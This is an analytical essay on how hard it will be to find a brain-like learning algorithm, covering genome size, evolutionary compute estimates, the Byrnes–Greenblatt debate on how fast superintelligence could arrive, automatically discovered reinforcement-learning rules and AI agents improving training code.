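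Tens of megabytes of code would take a long time to write, even for people who knew what they were building. At 40 characters a line, the 64 megabytes of DNA that selection protects would fill 1.6 million lines of code. By an old rule of thumb, a programmer on a large project finishes about ten lines a day, or 2,500 a year, so writing them would take 640 person-years. The low budget of 3 megabytes would take 30 person-years. Source code is more repetitive than DNA, so the same information might fill several times as many lines, but the learning algorithm may account for only a small part of either total.

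A commenter under Byrnes's 2025 essay argued that the information in the genome is probably compressed, and that compressed information looks like noise. Compression removes the patterns that make data predictable. The commenter therefore expected the genome to be hard to decipher and to contain more separate ideas than an elegant Python program would. Byrnes replied that he expected engineers to work out how this kind of learning algorithm should function, then write and test their own. He didn't expect anyone to find the algorithm by scrutinising DNA.

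That reply answers the objection about noise, since someone who discovers a principle doesn't have to decode the DNA that implements it. But if Minsky was right that intelligence has no single core, engineers would still have to discover many unrelated tricks one at a time.

### What evolution's search cost

Natural selection found a human-level learner, so the computation it used gives a rough estimate of how much a search without insight would need. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated it at about 10^41 operations. She multiplied the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^25 operations a second for all the nervous systems alive at one time, a figure she based partly on the world's 10^21 nematode worms. The total is about 200 trillion times the computation that xAI used to train Grok 4. It covers only nervous systems, and rerunning evolution would also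 require simulating bodies and their surroundings.

Engineers should need much less computation than evolution did. Natural selection favored any trait that led to more surviving offspring, whether that was intelligence, thicker fur or resistance to parasites, and much of the computation in Cotra's total took place in worms that were not becoming more intelligent. Engineers can select for learning ability directly. But even a billionth of evolution's computation would be 10^32 operations, or 200,000 times as much as Grok 4's training used. Anyone who expects the search to take little computation therefore has to expect most of the reduction to come from understanding how learning works.

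An evolutionary search could also require much more computation than Cotra estimates. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), point out that intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it hardly ever evolves elsewhere. If only one Earth-like planet in a billion produced intelligent life, the search would be expected to take a billion times as many operations, or 10^50.

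Other animals provide some evidence that this selection effect doesn't distort so badly. In slides published by MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, Shulman notes that octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent from a common ancestor like a flatworm. People could still ask how intelligence arose if octopuses weren't clever, so the octopus is a more or less independent case. Shulman leaves open that human intelligence could still be rare, either because the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a person is very hard or because the common ancestor had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

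*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a LessWrong post, draws the bolder conclusion from the same pattern that people have already found most of what there was to find, and that an algorithm suddenly thousands of times better is unlikely. It argues that evolution reached similar solutions in distant lineages, and that researchers then rediscovered them faster, as neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference. The convergence is good evidence that useful learning algorithms are not extraordinarily rare. It is much less certain that today's networks are the same solution as the cortex, because nobody knows how the cortex learns.

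### Flight, and who invents learning algorithms

Byrnes expects the inventors of human-level AI to replace most of evolution's search with understanding, as the Wright brothers did. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he observes that the brothers took ideas from soaring birds but did not breed aircraft over many generations. They studied how birds fly, learned what they could about aerodynamics, and built and tested aircraft.

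The history of flight supports Byrnes on the method but is less encouraging about how long it takes. George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799, and the Wrights first flew under power in 1903. The Wrights measured the lift of about 200 model wings in a wind tunnel, which let them improve the wing before they had an engine. Researchers who study the cortex have no comparable way to test one part of its algorithm on its own. In artificial photosynthesis, another of Byrnes's examples, engineers use the approach he describes and are still trying to make it work.

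In the 2021 essay, Byrnes also wrote that people had invented, understood and programmed every learning algorithm his readers had heard of, and that automated search had discovered none of them. He allowed that there might be exceptions but knew of none that had led to state-of-the-art results. He thought this was because automated search suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for a person to write, such as one that labels photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and, he believes, rest on a few general principles.

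At least one exception already existed in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described a computer search that found a complete rule for updating an agent, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. The search used toy problems, but the rule also worked reasonably well on Atari video games. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) reported a state-of-the-art algorithm from a narrower search. Human theorists had supplied a template that guaranteed the agent would keep improving, and the computer filled in one function.

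In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues published a much stronger result in *Nature*. Programmers usually write the formula that determines how an agent should change after each experience. Oh and colleagues replaced this formula with a neural network that started with random settings. Many agents learned from this network as they played different games, and the computer kept adjusting the network in whatever direction improved their scores. The agents also made predictions whose meaning the researchers had not specified. Some turned out to anticipate large rewards, and others anticipated how varied the agent's own choices would soon be.

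The team first developed the rule, which they call DiscoRL, on 57 Atari games. It also performed well on types of game not used to discover it. On several difficult benchmarks, DiscoRL equalled or beat the best existing algorithms, and it improved as the team added more games. This is a clear counterexample to Byrnes's claim about history, and his proviso about state-of-the-art results no longer holds. However, the search found only one component of the learning system. People did the rest, including designing the agents' networks, choosing the games and supplying the method for adjusting everything.

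The search for DiscoRL also took fairly little computation. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that the larger version, developed on 103 games, took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips. Even at the chips' top speed, that is less than 3 × 10^22 operations, under a ten-thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. The search could use so little because it doesn't take long to see whether an agent is learning to play a simple game. It might take much longer to tell how good a human-level learner is. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a single twenty-year trial would use about 20 times as much computation as the whole search for DiscoRL.

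Gaspard tried a similar search on a small budget, with eight graphics cards and 16 games generated by random neural networks. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games. But its average score was lower than DQN's, an algorithm researchers published in 2015, on all six human-designed games. On a simulated moon landing, for example, the untrained rule averaged −185, the trained one 47 and DQN 188. Because there was only one search, we can't tell whether a larger budget would close the gap.

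### AI systems as algorithm designers

By 2026 language models were also taking over some of the reasoning that Byrnes assigns to people. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist (2026)* describes a system in which language-model agents propose changes to a training algorithm, write the code, test it and use the results to choose the next change. Starting from GRPO, a common method for training language models with rewards, the agents found better versions. The search took a lot of compute because each candidate needed a full training run. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search (2026)*, a language model designs the starting network and the range of alternatives that a conventional search then explores, a job that human designers used to do.

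*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how good such systems are at improving learning algorithms. It tested six AI systems, at various levels of reasoning effort, on ten research projects that each came with a working training algorithm. In each run, the system had four hours on one chip to rewrite the code. The researchers then used the new code to train a model from scratch for up to 12 hours, and scored the model on a test the system had never been able to run. A score of 0.1 meant that the new code did as well as the original, and 1 meant a perfect result.

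The average was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.25. More than two fifths of the attempts made the algorithm worse. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 changed only things like training budgets and numerical settings. The other 122 changed how the model learned or what it learned from, and averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. The share of submissions that changed the learning in this way rose from 8% to 64% when the agents used more reasoning effort.

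These scores understate what the agents achieved, because a perfect result may be impossible on most of the tasks and four hours is very little time for research. Still, the agents were improving algorithms that people had already invented, so Chi and colleagues' results don't show that an AI system can invent a new kind of learner. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that language models will remain the same general kind of research tool as code libraries and search engines. That description already seems too modest, because the agents proposed changes to algorithms and tested them, which a code library doesn't do.

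### The transformer as a worked case

The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, is a good recent example of a short design that took a long time to find. OpenAI's published code for GPT-2's network is under 200 lines, although it relies on a large library for the basic mathematics. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, about 30 years after the standard method for training neural networks became popular and 20 years after the LSTM, the design it largely replaced. Many capable people were looking for better networks throughout that time.

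The short code didn't make the idea's value obvious either. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2) (2026)*, Byrnes notes that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with model size. He gives the same explanation for why researchers didn't correct the balance between model size and training data until 2022. The mistake did little harm until models became very large, and finding it meant training many large models. Searching for a design therefore includes recognising a good idea, which may take far more work than writing it down.

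MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments that fit this account. Most of the innovations the researchers tested gave small gains that didn't depend on scale. Together they improved efficiency less than tenfold and accounted for under 10% of the total improvement the researchers extrapolated to 2025. Most of the total came from changes that help more as computation increases. A lone researcher with one graphics card might therefore have tried the transformer and seen only a modest benefit.

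Byrnes expects the brain's algorithm to be different, because he thinks one gaming card could train it. If he is right, thousands of people already have the equipment to test the correct idea, so a lack of computing power can't explain why nobody has succeeded. The idea would then have to be hard to think of, or useless until several other pieces are in place. Either could be true of a short algorithm, and either would be a reason to doubt that short designs take little effort to find.

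### One idea or many

Whether human-level AI arrives suddenly depends on how the missing design divides into parts. Some people infer a sudden arrival from the brain's compact design, but designs of the same length can lead to sudden or gradual progress. Suppose engineers lack 300 bits of the design. If the parts don't improve performance until all of them are present, performance stays flat while the engineers search and jumps when they finish. If the 300 bits consist of 30 separate improvements, performance rises in 30 steps, and competitors can copy each one.

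This was a large part of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject on a shared blog in 2008. MIRI (2013) later published the exchange as a book. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter most, so one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought that intelligence consists mainly of many useful pieces of knowledge and technique. He expected that no single team would discover them all and that firms would trade or copy them, so progress would spread across the economy.

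The two features that people attribute to a simple core, that it is easy to find and that it arrives suddenly, are hard to combine. Trial and error finds a design easily when each part brings some benefit by itself, but progress then tends to be gradual. If the parts work only together, the advance is sudden, but trial and error gets no guidance along the way. An advance can be both easy to find and sudden only if the part that has to be found all at once is very short, given what researchers already know. Finding a missing idea of 20 bits, for example, would take about a million blind tries, and far fewer for someone with a good theory. We can't tell from the genome whether the missing part is that short.

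Natural selection built the human brain through a long series of ancestors whose brains all worked. The design must therefore have had useful partial versions, which suggests that engineers could also reach it in steps. But an early version has to impress people who already have language models. A program that learned as well as a mouse would be a major scientific advance but might still attract few customers. Byrnes similarly says the new approach will struggle to get money and attention until it can do things that language models can't. Its public effects could therefore arrive suddenly even if the technical progress was gradual.

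### Zero to thirty person-years

Byrnes expects the last stage to be extremely short. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that once the new kind of AI is clearly relevant, it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. By his account, the same stage takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. He expects the stage to last between zero and two calendar years, and he wouldn't rule out one training run that gets all the way to superintelligence. He thinks, without much confidence, that the new approach will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

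Byrnes expects most of the work to come before anyone takes a brain-like approach seriously, because a system that can use language and do original intellectual work has already overcome every obstacle he can think of. Language models became useful early by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to build up its own understanding, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Once it could do that, Byrnes expects engineers to improve it quickly by making it bigger and faster and running many copies. If they got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

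Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that an inferior version nearly always comes first. Engineers would probably combine it with language models or make it rely more on imitating people than brains do, and either would produce useful results sooner. He also expects the first versions to need about a thousand times as much computation as the brain. He thinks someone with a large cluster would have a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

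Greenblatt also disputes the comparison with Go. Programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability at both chess and Go. He estimates that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much computation to far surpass the best human as to reach the level of a skilled amateur. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* adds that a tiny program can predict the whole world of Go exactly, and that AlphaZero played far more games than any person could. Success at Go is therefore weak evidence about how fast a system could improve at running a company, where no simulator can supply millions of realistic practice runs.

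Greenblatt put the chance of one version of the sudden scenario at about 3%. In that version, a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. His estimate assumes that the other groups are not deliberately holding back. He said the 3% was not very stable, and that he might go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree. Byrnes allows up to two years and any number of chips a small group could afford, so the 3% covers only part of what Byrnes predicts. Greenblatt gave about 10% to a broader possibility, in which AI makes a sudden jump equal to at least two years of ordinary progress before it can fully automate AI research.

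Byrnes asks critics to name the bottleneck that would slow the new AI's progress from impressive to superintelligent. Greenblatt answers that it is the thousandfold inefficiency, which engineers would have to reduce through a long series of improvements. This is their main disagreement, and the history of language models offers a partial test of it.

### What language models suggest

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes sides with the view that, once people in machine learning know what they are trying to do, they quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The opposing view is that there are always many more improvements to find, which take thousands of person-years and add up to a gain of several orders of magnitude. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and its correct settings, better learning algorithms have made training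 less than ten times more efficient since 2018.

Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small language model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. He chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show that his account is possible but don't confirm it. The emphasis on data comes from *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress (2025)*, which argues from experience, without detailed evidence, that forecasters often credit algorithms with gains that came from better data.

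Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls after the first model reaches it. Two summaries of the data give 16-fold and 60-fold reductions a year, and the post's forecast for the next year is 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200. Some of this may again be progress in data, because developers who are catching up can learn from the leading models' outputs. The range is so wide that we can conclude little from the overall rate.

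Even if Byrnes's tenfold figure is right, it leaves out much of what developers had to do, because he puts longer context, better data and training for step-by-step reasoning in separate categories. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to models trained to reason. Developers of brain-like AI might also need several additions of that size, each found separately. Byrnes replies that his predicted AI would depend less on data and computation, so people could test improvements faster. He also says such comparisons are not strong evidence for either school.

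Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is similarly cautious. Many past algorithmic gains grew with computation, which Forethought takes as weak evidence against using the record of such gains to predict how much algorithms will improve. The same fact can support an argument for or against a rapid, software-driven advance, depending on other assumptions.

Byrnes is far more confident that language models themselves won't become superintelligent. He rules it out, "not soon, not ever", whatever developers add to them. He gives no argument for this in the essay and acknowledges that he could be wrong. To meet his standard for superintelligence, an AI would have to conceive a business, found it and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue with no human help.

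The evidence since Byrnes wrote the essay in 2025 has gone against an early plateau. Besides the acceleration it found in April 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped its general capabilities index in September and led on mathematics, though not on software engineering. These measurements don't test whether a model can run a company unaided for years, so they don't refute Byrnes. But a reader who accepts every step from the small genome to a compact learning algorithm can still expect language models to reach that ability before anyone rediscovers the algorithm, because a short design in the brain doesn't rule out a different route that takes more data and computation.
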